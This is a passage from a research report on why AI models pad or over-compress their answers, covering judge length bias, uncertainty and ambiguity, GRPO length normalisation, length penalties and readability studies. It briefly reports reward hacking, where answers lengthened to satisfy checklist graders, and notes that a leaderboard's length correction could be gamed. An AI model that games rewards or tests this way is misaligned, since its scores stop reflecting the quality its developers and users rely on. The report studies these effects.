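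The table shows how these corrections affected the assistants trained with them. The length-controlled win rate estimates how often a judge would choose an assistant's answers over a competitor's if both were the same length.

| Correction | Reduction in answer length | Effect on quality, as rated by a model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting a fitted curve from the scores | 22% | Length-controlled win rate rose from 41.8% to 51.4% |
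| Retraining with a fitted curve | 22% | Length-controlled win rate rose from 68.1% to 70.2% |
| Counterfactual pairs | 45% | Length-controlled win rate rose from 19.0% to 37.2% |
| Length reward that depends on the request | 13% | Won 37% and lost 28% of comparisons with the uncorrected model |

The rows come from different models and opponents, so they can't be used to rank the corrections, but each shows that shorter answers need not be worse. However, all of the assistants were small open models, and Bu and colleagues report that some combinations of model and data had no length problem to begin with. A developer would have to test for the bias before deciding how much correction to apply.

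### How judges and leaderboards keep the bias alive

Developers tend to keep training methods that score well on the benchmarks they watch. If a benchmark rewards length, a correction that makes answers shorter can look like it made the model worse.

AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark, shows how large the effect can be. A judge model compares another model's answers to 805 requests with those of a fixed baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) tested the baseline, a version of GPT-4, against itself under different instructions. With no special instruction, its win rate was 50 per cent by definition. The rate rose to 64.3 per cent when the model was told to give as much detail as possible, and fell to 22.9 per cent when it was told to be concise.

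AlpacaEval's creators had originally left length alone because human raters showed a similar preference for it. Once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, developers could exploit that preference much further than human raters would probably have rewarded. Dubois and colleagues therefore fitted a regression that divides the judge's decision into three parts:

P(model wins) = logistic(model term + length term + request term)

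The logistic function is the same curve that turns reward gaps into probabilities. The model term reflects how good the model is compared with the baseline, and the request term allows for some requests being harder than others. The length term is

c × tanh(difference in length / typical difference in length)

where c is a number fitted for each model. The tanh function levels off, so that going from 1,000 extra words to 2,000 matters less than going from none to 1,000. After fitting all three terms, the researchers set the length term to zero and calculate the win rate again.

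Suppose the model and request terms add up to −0.4, c is 1, and the model's answer is longer than the baseline's by exactly the typical difference. The length term is then tanh(1), or 0.76, and the judge chooses the model's answer with probability logistic(0.36), or 59 per cent. Without the length term, the probability is logistic(−0.4), or 40 per cent, which ranks the model below the baseline.

On the corrected measure, GPT-4 scored 41.9 per cent when told to be concise and 51.6 per cent when told to be detailed, a much narrower range than before. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena also rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Many open models that had gone through preference training fell in the ranking, while an older version of GPT-4 that gave short answers rose by 20 places. But the correction could be exploited in a new way. A developer could cut a model's bad answers down to a few characters so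 that the regression would attribute their failure to length. Dubois and colleagues limited how large c could become, which reduced the gain from this trick but did not eliminate it.

Leaderboards based on human votes can also adjust for length. Chatbot Arena has a version of its ranking that does this, and its style controls also adjust for formatting by counting headers, lists and pieces of bold text. Each count is added as a term in the regression, so the ranking compares models as if their answers were equally long and formatted alike. Huang and colleagues checked their own correction against the length-controlled ranking, which generally agreed with their corrected rankings better than the ordinary ranking did.

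These controls remove the reward for length but don't penalize a model for wasting the reader's time. Setting the length term to zero treats a 600-word answer as though it were as long as the baseline's. If the judge finds the content equally good, the 600-word answer scores the same as a 200-word one, although the reader has three times as much text to read. A high length-controlled win rate is therefore not evidence that a model is concise.

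Huang and colleagues examined the ten highest-ranked reward models of a common type on a public benchmark in August 2024 and found severe length bias in eight. Developers use such models both to train assistants and to evaluate them, so the same bias can affect an assistant's training and the test meant to check it.

### Whether longer answers win because they contain more

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that length helps an answer win mainly because longer answers tend to contain more information, not because judges reward length as such. They divide the quality a judge sees into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length.

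In one experiment, researchers changed GPT-4's answers and had a model judge compare them with the originals. Repeating the same answer three times made it much longer without adding information, and the repeated version lost more often than it won, so the judge was not merely counting words. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost, as did concise ones. Detailed answers that covered the subject thoroughly won.

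Human raters mostly agreed with the model judge. They preferred the detailed version to the standard one 62 per cent of the time and the concise version only 11 per cent of the time. The length-controlled win rate for the concise version was 35 per cent, far above the rate at which raters chose it. The length-controlled figure can still be right, because it estimates what would happen if both answers were equally long, but correcting for length can remove a preference that people really have.

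The same researchers tested how much of the benefit of direct preference optimisation remains when answers are compared with others of similar length. They used Tülu 2, a family of open models in three sizes, whose answers grew about 40 per cent longer during this training. Training raised the win rate by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points against AlpacaEval's usual baseline, and by 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points against answers from the same length band. Roughly 70 to 85 per cent of the improvement remained, far more than Singhal and colleagues found on general questions. However, the two studies used different data, and this one measured a judge's verdicts while Singhal and colleagues measured a reward model's scores. The length bands were also 200 words wide, so differences in length within a band could still have affected the results.

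Other evidence is harder to explain by information alone. Kim and colleagues changed the length of answers while keeping their meaning, and in 47 per cent of the pairs they tested, a reward model reversed its choice in most of the trials. The rewriting was not meant to add or remove information, though it may have changed the style. In one of Hu and colleagues' own examples, the task was to decide whether a tweet was offensive. The judge chose an answer of more than 500 words, while people chose a shorter one. Hu and colleagues attribute the judge's mistake to the extra information in the long answer.

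That case also suggests a limit of using information mass to measure quality, since information mass counts how much an answer contains, not how much of it the reader needs. Jupiter's mass and diameter would add to the information mass of Gemini's reply, although the user had asked only for a name. Raters in these comparisons usually don't have to use the answer they choose, so an extra paragraph bothers them little, and long explanations can be persuasive for reasons other than their content.

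## Padding caused by uncertainty, vague requests and missing knowledge of the reader

Training sets a model's usual response length, but a reply can grow longer because the model is uncertain of the answer, because the request has several possible meanings, or because the model has no information about the reader. The first cause has more experimental evidence than the other two.

### Uncertainty

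A model without a clear answer can hedge or offer several possible answers. *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (Zhang, Das and Zhang, 2024) named this kind of behaviour verbosity compensation and compared it to people's hesitation when they are unsure. The paper defines a response as verbose if the prompt asked for a concise answer and fewer tokens could carry the same meaning.

They tested for it with questions, mostly about long documents such as research papers and novels, whose correct answers were one to three words long. They told 14 models to answer as concisely as possible, in a single phrase if they could, and counted every response of more than three tokens as verbose. Llama 3 70B was verbose least often, in 14 per cent of its answers, and GPT-4o was verbose in 29 per cent. The paper's text gives 74 per cent for Mistral 7B, but that model's rates on the five datasets average 54 per cent.

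When asked for the size of a dataset, which was 3,029, the model hedged by replying that it was very large. When asked which costumes some teenagers had to wear, it hedged by listing a pig, a donkey and a rabbit, though the correct answer was bunny costumes. Other verbose answers repeated part of the question, or added details or formatting.

Verbose answers were less often correct than concise ones. Their recall, the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the response, averaged 12 percentage points lower. The gap was widest on questions about research papers, where concise answers scored 62.8 per cent and verbose ones 42.4 per cent. Verbose answers scored lower in 63 of the 70 combinations of model and dataset. Extra words can raise recall but never lower it, so the real gap may be larger.

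The three-token limit is a crude test, however. "Pistacia has more species" counts as verbose, though its four words take almost no time to read. The list of three animals also counts, though nobody could shorten it without changing its meaning. The experiment is therefore better evidence that extra words accompany wrong answers than that uncertainty causes long, time-wasting padding.

Zhang and colleagues also measured uncertainty directly. For three open models they used perplexity, which is high when a model gives its own words low probabilities. For a closed model they measured how much its answers to the same question differed. Uncertainty rose with length in all four models. The researchers suggest that the first token may explain this. When a model is confident, an informative token such as the "16" in "16.5" has a high probability. When it is uncertain, the probabilities are more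 even, and a safe opening such as "Average" can come first. An answer can't end there, so the model has to keep writing. They support this explanation with a few examples, not a systematic test.

Hard questions might produce both long answers and wrong ones. Another of the researchers' experiments allows a rough check. Whenever a weaker model gave a verbose answer, they passed the question to a stronger one, so the final answer was verbose only if both models had been. For Mistral 7B and GPT-4o, this was the case on 16 per cent of questions, compared with about 15 per cent expected if the models were verbose independently of each other. For two other pairs it was 11 and 12 per cent, compared with about 7 expected. Different models were mostly verbose on different questions, so difficulty that all models share can explain only part of the pattern. Uncertainty specific to each model could also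 contribute.

### Newer evidence on length and error

No one seems to have directly replicated this work on current models. The nearest studies measure longer outputs, often including hidden reasoning. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) found that longer reasoning tended to precede wrong answers, even among questions of similar difficulty. In *U-Space* (2026), the median wrong attempt was 1.3 to 4.8 times as long as the median correct one, but the two groups overlapped so much that length was a poor predictor of whether any single answer was correct.

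Devic and colleagues concluded that length becomes a useful warning of error only after a model has had reasoning training. Althoubi (2026) disputes this in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. In open-ended mathematics, length separated right from wrong answers equally well in models with and without a reasoning mode switched on. The format of the answer did make a difference. The chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer was longer than a randomly chosen right one was 76 to 97 per cent in open-ended mathematics and 52 to 80 per cent on multiple-choice questions. A figure of 50 per cent would mean that length did not help to tell right answers from wrong ones.

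In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) found almost no link between answer length and correctness in 34 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On multiple-choice questions about radiology, the median correct answer had 280 tokens and the median wrong one 256. When the models also received a report with relevant evidence, the medians were 660 and 668. Readers therefore can't safely treat length as a sign of error in a current model's answer.

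Hedging is also a doubtful sign of error. Althoubi counted expressions such as "maybe" and "perhaps" in one model's mathematical answers. The count predicted errors well, but did no better than chance once he controlled for length, because longer texts contain more such words. However, *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) reports that hedges were more frequent in wrong reasoning than in correct reasoning of the same length. The difference was statistically significant on one of two tasks.

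Length may also cause some errors. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) told large models to keep their answers brief, and their accuracy rose by 26 points. But he had selected the 115 problems in this experiment because large models did worse on them than small ones, so almost any change of instructions might have helped the large models.

### Vague requests

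When a request has several meanings, a model can ask which one the user intends, guess, or answer all of them, but models seldom ask. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. When told to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous ones, though they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When told to answer the same questions, they nearly always did, and even the models that asked for clarification most often did so in only about 5 per cent of cases. The newest of these models was GPT-4.1, and the prompt requested an answer, which discouraged clarifying questions.

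Saparina and Lapata (2025) observe in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* that models often choose one interpretation of an ambiguous request without indicating that they have done so. Models may be more likely to cover several interpretations when none stands out, as with the unclear messages in YapBench, where some models wrote hundreds of unnecessary characters.

Models probably avoid asking partly because preference training usually scores one reply at a time. A clarifying question contains no answer, so it can look less helpful than a reply that attempts one, even if asking would lead to a better answer in the next reply. Su and Cardie suggest that such rewards explain their results, but they did not test this. Answering every likely meaning also looks safe. Suppose a user asks how to reset a phone, and there is a 50 per cent chance that they mean restarting it, 30 per cent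 that they mean erasing it and 20 per cent that they mean changing a forgotten passcode. Guessing the most likely meaning is right half the time, while a reply with all three sets of instructions always contains the right one.

That safety adds to the user's reading time. The table uses illustrative assumptions, not measurements: the full reading speed given earlier (0.23 seconds per word), a 12-word clarifying question, and 15 seconds for the user to respond and receive the next reply.

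| What the model does | User's time if each answer has 80 words | User's time if each answer has 30 words |
|---|---|---|
| Answers all three readings | 55 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Asks, then answers | 36 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Guesses, with a 50% chance of being right | 35 seconds | 18 seconds |
| Guesses, with a 90% chance of being right | 22 seconds | 9 seconds |

Asking a clarifying question is more useful when the answers are long and no interpretation of the request is much more likely than the others. But the user loses far more than 15 seconds if they leave the model to work and return an hour later to find only a question.

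The figures for guessing also assume that the user notices a wrong guess. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) shows what can happen when the user does not. In its experiments, a simulated user revealed complete instructions one piece per message. In one example, the first message asked only how long it would be before Jay was ready for a snowball fight, and later ones gave the number of snowballs he needed and how fast they melted. Average performance fell from 90 per cent with complete instructions to 65 per cent with split ones. The models tended to write long replies early on, filling in missing details with assumptions, and then relied on those replies even after the real details arrived.

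Models would miss some ambiguities even if they were more willing to ask. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) points out that two films may share a title while a model has information about only one. A question about that title then has a single meaning for the model, so it has no reason to ask which film the user means or to cover both. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), people rarely asked directly about ambiguous wording, while models sometimes did.

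As a compromise, Saparina and Lapata propose training a model to list the possible readings of a request with an answer to each. The training rewards complete coverage when a request is ambiguous and penalises invented alternatives when it is clear. If each reading has a label, the user can go straight to the right one, so covering them all adds less reading than the table suggests.

### An unknown reader

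Someone explaining a procedure to a colleague can leave out what the colleague already knows, stop if the colleague looks bored, and go back if the colleague looks confused. A model has only the text of the conversation and whatever else the software supplies. If the user plans to forward the reply, the model may have no information about the recipient. Writing for someone who might know very little is reasonable, but it gives most readers material they don't need.

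The evidence for this explanation is indirect. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), reference answers by experts averaged 536 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 2,320. Much of the extra text in the models' answers was headings, general background, and explanations of each part of a law, even parts that nobody disputed. The experts stated the ruling and the main authorities directly. But the benchmark did not vary the reader, so the models might have written just as much if told the reader was an expert.

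In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) labelled the contents of 500 answers from ten mostly small models. The minimal answer made up about 42 per cent of the text. Additional helpful information accounted for about 21 per cent, irrelevant material for 18, explanations for 11.5 and conversational phrases for 5. In about 19 per cent of the answers, other text, usually conversational, came before the minimal answer.

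The examples below are invented. Someone asks for the deadline for claiming March travel expenses, and the minimal sufficient answer is "30 April".

| Kind of padding | Example | When it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Restating the question | "You want to know when to claim your March travel expenses." | The reader needs to check that the model understood a complicated request |
| Defining a familiar term | "Travel expenses are costs such as fares and hotels." | The reader is new to the subject |
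| Background | "The company introduced monthly deadlines in 2023." | The reader wants to challenge or change the rule |
| Showing the working | "Claims are due 30 days after the month ends." | The reader has to check the answer or apply the rule again |
| Covering another reading | "If you meant company card receipts, the deadline is 15 April." | The reader may well have meant the other thing |
| General caveat | "Policies can change, so check with your finance team." | There is a specific reason for doubt, and the caveat names it |
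| Closing summary | "In short, submit your claim by 30 April." | The text before it is several pages long |
| Offer of further help | "I can also help you fill in the form." | The reader did not know that this was possible |

General caveats are the hardest of these to justify because they fit almost any answer, so they don't help the reader decide how far to trust this one.

### Telling these causes from a trained habit

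Supplying missing information while keeping the model and the question the same can show whether the model pads its answer because it lacks that information or out of habit. If the extra text disappears when the prompt includes the relevant evidence, a clearer request or a description of the reader, the lack of it probably caused the padding. If the model still defines "travel expenses" after being told that the reader is an accountant, habit is the more likely cause.

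*Thinking in a Crowd* (2025) describes an experiment of this kind. With a reasoning mode switched on, responses were shortest when the added information was helpful and longest when it was misleading, perhaps because the model tried to reconcile conflicting claims. Training alone can't explain that difference, since only the added information changed.

*Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) compares models' answers to the same questions about images when the evidence came in one message and when it came in pieces. When it came in one message, medium-length answers were the most accurate, at 59 per cent, compared with 56 for the shortest fifth and 41 for the longest. When it came in pieces, accuracy fell steadily with length, from 49 to 41 per cent. The paper recommends comparing a reply with the same model's usual length on the same question, and treating an unusually long one as a sign that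 the model lacks evidence.

Uncertainty and vague requests probably don't explain padding in answers to easy, clear questions. A model that correctly names Jupiter as the largest planet and then adds its diameter is unlikely to be uncertain, and the question has only one reading. Borisov and colleagues argue that even when messages are unclear, models reply at length because training has made them tend to offer help, not because they lack knowledge. Poddar and colleagues found that models from the same family had a similar mix of content in their responses regardless of size, which also suggests that training matters.

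If padding is a habit, it should also develop during training while the requests stay the same. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters as a model trained against checklists. Longer answers satisfied more of the items that required including something, but length had almost no relation to the items that required leaving something out. The study did not establish that the checklists caused the growth, but more uncertainty or vaguer requests seem unlikely to explain it.

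The two kinds of cause can also combine. Uncertainty may determine when a model writes more, while training determines whether it responds with a list of possibilities, a general caveat or a plain statement that it doesn't know.

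## Why training for correct answers can make prose longer or too dense

Training with verifiable rewards can make outputs longer or shorter. Outputs tend to grow because longer reasoning gives a model more chances to reach the right answer, and a detail of a widely used training algorithm can lengthen them further. But generating each token takes time and money, so developers also have a reason to penalize each one. Neither pressure rewards text for being easy to follow.

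### Why wrong answers grow longer

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in 2025, learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without example answers to imitate. Its responses grew steadily longer during training. Many researchers took this as a sign that the model was learning to check its work, which is probably part of the explanation, since trying a second method sometimes produces an answer that a shorter attempt would have missed. But Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that some of the growth may come from the training algorithm's arithmetic.

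The algorithm is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model writes four answers, of which two are right (reward 1) and two are wrong (reward 0). The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. Training makes the tokens in right answers more likely and those in wrong answers less likely. The original version of GRPO also divides each answer's contribution by its length:

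| Answer | Push on each token if the answer has 100 tokens | Push on each token if it has 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Right (+1) | +0.01 | +0.001 |
| Wrong (−1) | −0.01 | −0.001 |

When training divides the reward or penalty for an answer by the answer's length, each token in a wrong answer ten times as long as another gets only a tenth of the penalty. Training therefore favours long wrong answers over short wrong ones, although it favours short answers among those that are right.

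The overall effect on length therefore depends on how often the model is right. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) points out that hard training questions lead to more wrong answers, which makes outputs longer until the model can solve most of those questions. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a model trained on both right and wrong answers wrote longer outputs than one trained only on right answers.

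Liu and colleagues proposed a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, which omits the divisions by length and by standard deviation. They used both versions to train Alibaba's small open model Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics. Responses grew longer with both as rewards rose. With the original version, they kept growing even when rewards were improving more slowly. The correction restrained this growth and made wrong answers much shorter without hurting accuracy. The experiment therefore supports both explanations, since some of the growth accompanied better results and some came from the division.

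The size of the effect is disputed. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias has little influence in GRPO, because right and wrong answers roughly balance in each step, but is stronger in a later algorithm called GSPO. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm, and found the same division by length in all of them, although PPO's mathematical definition doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining code, where it does no harm because every block of text has the same length.

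### How much of this reaches the reader

The extra length should mostly be in the hidden reasoning, where another attempt at a problem can turn a wrong answer into a right one. Once the model has the result, explaining it at greater length can't make it more correct. But GRPO's division by length applies to the whole response, so it could lengthen the visible part too. In models without separate hidden reasoning, the reader sees all the extra text.

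In current models, the length of the reasoning and the length of the reply seem largely independent. Anthropic's developer guide *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* says that the model's effort setting controls how much it thinks but barely changes how long its replies are. Similarly, in YapBench, switching on hidden reasoning shortened some models' visible answers and lengthened others'.

Hidden reasoning can still affect the wording of a reply. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that after many tool calls (actions such as opening a file or running a program), the model can write dense shorthand that refers to thinking the user never saw. For example, a model might call a fault "the stale-path case" throughout its hidden notes. If its final report says only "fixed the stale-path case", the report is short, but the user can't tell which fault the model fixed.

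### Length penalties and their side effects

*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a simple form of length penalty:

reward = 1 − γ × length, if the answer is correct

reward = 0, if it is wrong

If the length penalty γ is 0.0001 per token, a correct answer scores 0.9 with 1,000 tokens and 0.7 with 3,000. With 10,000 tokens it scores 0, the same as a wrong answer, so the model would have no incentive to solve a problem that needed that many tokens. *Think Dense, Not Long* reports that simply adding a length penalty to the reward for correctness often makes models perform worse, partly because the penalty doesn't match the difficulty of the problem.

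Other penalties avoid this by comparing answers to the same question. In an experiment with Qwen3-4B, another small model from Alibaba, researchers penalised each correct answer according to its length relative to the other correct answers to that question. At the setting used for the results below, a correct answer scored between 0.6 and 1, and a wrong one scored 0. The model's responses became shorter, and its accuracy on competition mathematics held up.

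The training also changed how the model handled other tasks. Given a text of about 2,500 tokens with one spelling mistake, the original model went through it word by word and counted the mistakes correctly 94 per cent of the time. The penalised model was correct 84 per cent of the time. With about 100 attempts per model, this difference is suggestive but not conclusive. In half of its failures, the penalised model had checked whole paragraphs at a time and found nothing wrong. When told to think step by step, it went back to checking word by word.

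Some of the other changes were harmless or even useful. When a planted hint had changed the model's answer, the model more often acknowledged in its reasoning that it had relied on the hint. Its refusals of requests involving fraud or deception became terser. In a test based on real chats, it was no more likely than before to give too little information. But the penalty counted hidden reasoning and visible answers together, and the researchers didn't measure how easy the answers were to read.

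### When a shorter text costs more time

A length penalty treats all tokens alike, so deleting an irrelevant 50-token paragraph reduces the penalty as much as deleting 50 small words that show how the sentences fit together. Deleting those small words may make the text slower to read, even though it is shorter.

The time saved by a shorter text can disappear if even a few readers don't understand it, as the engineer's note about login errors from the beginning of this report shows. At 0.23 seconds per word, the ten-word note takes 2.3 seconds to read and the thirty-word explanation 6.9, so the note saves each reader 4.6 seconds. Suppose a reader who doesn't understand the note loses a minute looking up its terms or asking a colleague. The note then takes more time overall than the explanation if more than about 1 in 13 readers get stuck (4.6 / 60 = 7.7 per cent).

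People seem to allow for this when they speak and write. For example, research on language production has found that English speakers are more likely to include the optional "that" in "she knew that the answer was wrong" when the words after it are hard to predict. The extra word spreads the information out and gives the listener a little more time. A program that checks a mathematical result doesn't reward a model for doing the same.

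### What makes recent machine prose hard to read

Clark, Martin and Mahowald tested whether language models overuse constructions that slow readers down in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (October 2026). They chose six kinds of feature that earlier experiments had linked to difficulty. The examples in the table come from the models' replies, and the plainer versions are illustrative.

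| Feature | Example | Plainer version |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word sequences | "Every behavioral test was verified red against the original" | Every test failed on the original code, as it should have |
| Long distances between grammatically linked words | "Has the building had water, mold, structural, or insurance claims?" | Has anyone made an insurance claim on the building, or reported water, mould or structural damage? |
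| Object relative clauses, especially without "that" | "the job you hate" | the job that you hate |
| Three or more nouns in a row | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | something that generates soundtracks for horror movies |
| Nouns used as verbs | "calendar it" | put it in your calendar |
| Lifeless subjects with verbs that normally need a living one | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" | The conversation keeps going back to where it started |

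Most of the plainer versions are longer, so Clark and colleagues suspected that pressure to save tokens might produce these features. People use all of them too, and nobody struggles with "the job you hate". The difficulty depends on how often the features occur and how many a reader has to deal with at once.

The researchers collected text from 14 models. Nine were at or near the frontier: four Claude models, three from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five were small open models from the Llama and Olmo families. The texts were of three kinds:

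- 120 casual conversations on ten topics, with another model playing the user.
- 45 coding sessions, in which the nine larger models looked for bugs in real software and explained their fixes to a simulated owner who was not an expert on the code.
- 980 persuasive essays on seven school assignments.

Clark and colleagues analysed only the final reply in each turn of the conversations and coding sessions, so those results describe text that a user would read, not hidden reasoning.

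The researchers first compared the models' writing with human writing, using film and television subtitles for the conversations, Stack Exchange posts for the coding sessions, and 2,934 highly rated student essays. All nine larger models used more rare word sequences and more inanimate grammatical subjects than the human writers. Most also placed grammatically linked words farther apart, strung more nouns together and, in conversation, used more object relative clauses without "that".

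These human texts are imperfect matches for chatbot output. Subtitles are mostly scripted dialogue, while a chatbot often has to explain something. The comparison for rare word sequences and lifeless subjects relies on the essays, which were written by students in grades 6 to 12, roughly ages 11 to 18. Professional adult writers might use more of both.

The other comparison is between each text and a paraphrase of itself, which avoids this problem. Clark and colleagues machine-translated every sentence into Japanese and back into English. This roughly preserves the meaning but tends to replace unusual wording with common wording. If a feature becomes rarer after translation, the model had probably used it where more ordinary wording was available.

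In all three kinds of text, nearly all the larger models' originals had more rare word sequences than the paraphrases. The same was largely true of nouns used as verbs, inanimate subjects and object relative clauses without "that". Object relative clauses with "that" were less common in the originals, which suggests that the models tend to leave out optional words. Stacked nouns and long distances between linked words were more common in the originals of the conversations and coding sessions, but not consistently in the essays. Differences were generally smaller in the essays, perhaps because each was a reply to a single prompt, whereas a long exchange may encourage a model to compress what it says.

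Translation would probably make any text more ordinary, including text by people, so a difference between a text and its paraphrase doesn't prove there is a problem by itself. But the size of the difference varied between models. Text from the small Llama models and from the base and instruction-tuned versions of Olmo, also a small model, changed least in translation. Text from Olmo Think, the reasoning version, changed about as much as text from the frontier models. Within the Olmo family, the differences grew from the base version to the instruction-tuned version to the reasoning version. This fits the idea that post-training, and reasoning training in particular, causes the differences, though Olmo is only one family of models.

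The study shows that recent models overuse features known to slow readers. It didn't test the texts on readers, so it doesn't show how much longer the models' replies take to read or how often people misunderstand them. The evidence that those features slow readers comes from earlier experiments on people, most of which tested one construction at a time in carefully prepared sentences.

### Testing whether a length penalty is the cause

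Clark and colleagues then trained a small model themselves to see whether a length penalty could change its grammar. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and a simple task, turning a structured description of an event into one English sentence. Most of the events had two correct phrasings, one of which was a token shorter, such as "gave his wife a gift" and "gave a gift to his wife", or "knew the answer was wrong" and "knew that the answer was wrong". The reward was

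reward = 1 if the sentence is correct and properly formatted, otherwise 0, minus λ × number of tokens

The researchers set λ at 0, 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1. They also varied β, which, as in preference training, controls how firmly training holds the model near its starting point. For two correct sentences that differ by one token, the odds in favour of the shorter one should rise by a factor of e^(λ/β). If the model starts out evenly split and β is 0.04, the formula gives:

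| Penalty per token (λ) | Predicted share of the shorter phrasing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 56% |
| 0.03 | 68% |
| 0.1 | 92% |

In the experiment, the share of shorter phrasings rose gradually with the penalty when β was 0.04. With β at 0, even the smallest penalty made the model choose the shorter phrasing, without the optional "that", in over 98 per cent of cases, regardless of context. Without any penalty, that share ranged from 0 to 100 per cent between training runs, so the penalty made all the runs favour the shorter phrasing. The researchers used the corrected loss from Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by length, so that division can't explain the result.

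The model also began to drop "that" after "sure" and "so", although these constructions were not part of the training. Clark and colleagues also tested four less closely related choices, and only one shifted. The model came to prefer "the old house's roof" to "the roof of the old house", but only when β was 0. It didn't become more likely to choose an active sentence over a longer passive one, or "to" over "in order to". It already preferred "all the cookies" to "all of the cookies" so strongly that there was little room for change.

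This experiment shows that a length penalty can change a model's grammar without anyone telling it to write densely. It is much weaker evidence about the prose of frontier models, because the model was tiny by current standards, wrote single sentences, and learned to prefer phrasings that are easy to read. The experiment didn't test whether a penalty leads to stacked nouns, nouns used as verbs, or conversations that keep referring back to themselves. Some of these may have another cause, such as raters who enjoy vivid phrases. Outsiders also don't know whether the leading developers use a length penalty or, if they do, how large it is.

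### Changes between recent models

Users complained about both terseness and wordiness in 2026. In May, The Closing Window's *Opus 4.7 is Terse* (2026), a newsletter by a regular user of Claude, reported that the model's analyses, progress reports and closing summaries had become harder to follow, especially on complex projects. In August, The AI Downside's *‘It Answers in Poetry Now’* (2026) collected complaints from Reddit that newer versions of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT were wordier and buried short answers under jargon. These are anecdotes, and The AI Downside is a blog devoted to criticising AI, so they can't show how common either problem is. Both complaints can apply to the same reply, if it makes too many points and compresses each of them too much.

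*Write better with Claude Fable 5.1*, a tutorial from the training company DAIR.AI, warns that the model's sentences can run long, that its paragraphs may contain too many ideas, and that it may use figures of speech in place of literal statements. The tutorial covers an instruction that Anthropic supplies to counter these problems.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it said the model communicated better than Opus 5, whose communication had been a concern for users (Oberoi, 2026, *Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 packs more brains for fewer bucks*). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) makes a similar claim for that model.

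Clark and colleagues' results support the claim about Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons of features linked to difficulty, across all three kinds of text. In eight comparisons, the 95 per cent intervals didn't overlap. The samples were small, with ten conversations and five coding sessions per model, but a pattern this consistent is unlikely to be due to chance.

*Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) describes a separate analysis with a similar result, in which the marketing agency Graphite compared articles by ten models and by people on 9,974 topics. Opus 5.5's overall word choice was closer to people's than Opus 5's was, with scores of 0.052 and 0.064 on a measure of the difference. Graphite still found 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns that Opus 5.5 used at least twice as often as people did. Prose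 that resembles human writing isn't necessarily easy to read, since plenty of human writing is difficult.

Opus 5.5 also tends to use fewer tokens than Opus 5 for the same task, according to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*. This suggests that a developer can save tokens without making the prose denser, perhaps by cutting text that nobody reads. The replies themselves may not be shorter.

The evidence so far on Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, comes from Anthropic. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that testers found the model clearer than earlier Fable models, but gives no measurement. Clark and colleagues' study came out before the release. Anthropic's guide to the model still has a section for developers on making reports easy to follow when users read them after long tasks.

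## How the cost of a text divides between sender and recipients

Every recipient loses time to padding that the sender could remove once, so whether editing is worthwhile depends largely on how many people will read the text.

### When editing saves the group time

If n recipients each read L words at r words a minute, their total reading time in minutes is

reading time = n × L / r

Suppose the sender first spends e minutes cutting the text to S words. The group as a whole saves time if

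n × (L − S) / r > e

Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, estimated from 190 studies with 18,573 participants that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that speed, cutting a 900-word project update to the 150 words its readers need saves each of them 750 / 238 = 3.2 minutes. If the cutting takes the sender ten minutes, three readers save 9.5 minutes in total and four save 12.6, so the edit saves time overall when the update has at least four readers.

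| Readers | Reading time saved | Gain to the group after ten minutes of editing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 minutes | −6.8 minutes |
| 4 | 12.6 minutes | 2.6 minutes |
| 10 | 31.5 minutes | 21.5 minutes |
| 50 | 158 minutes | 148 minutes |

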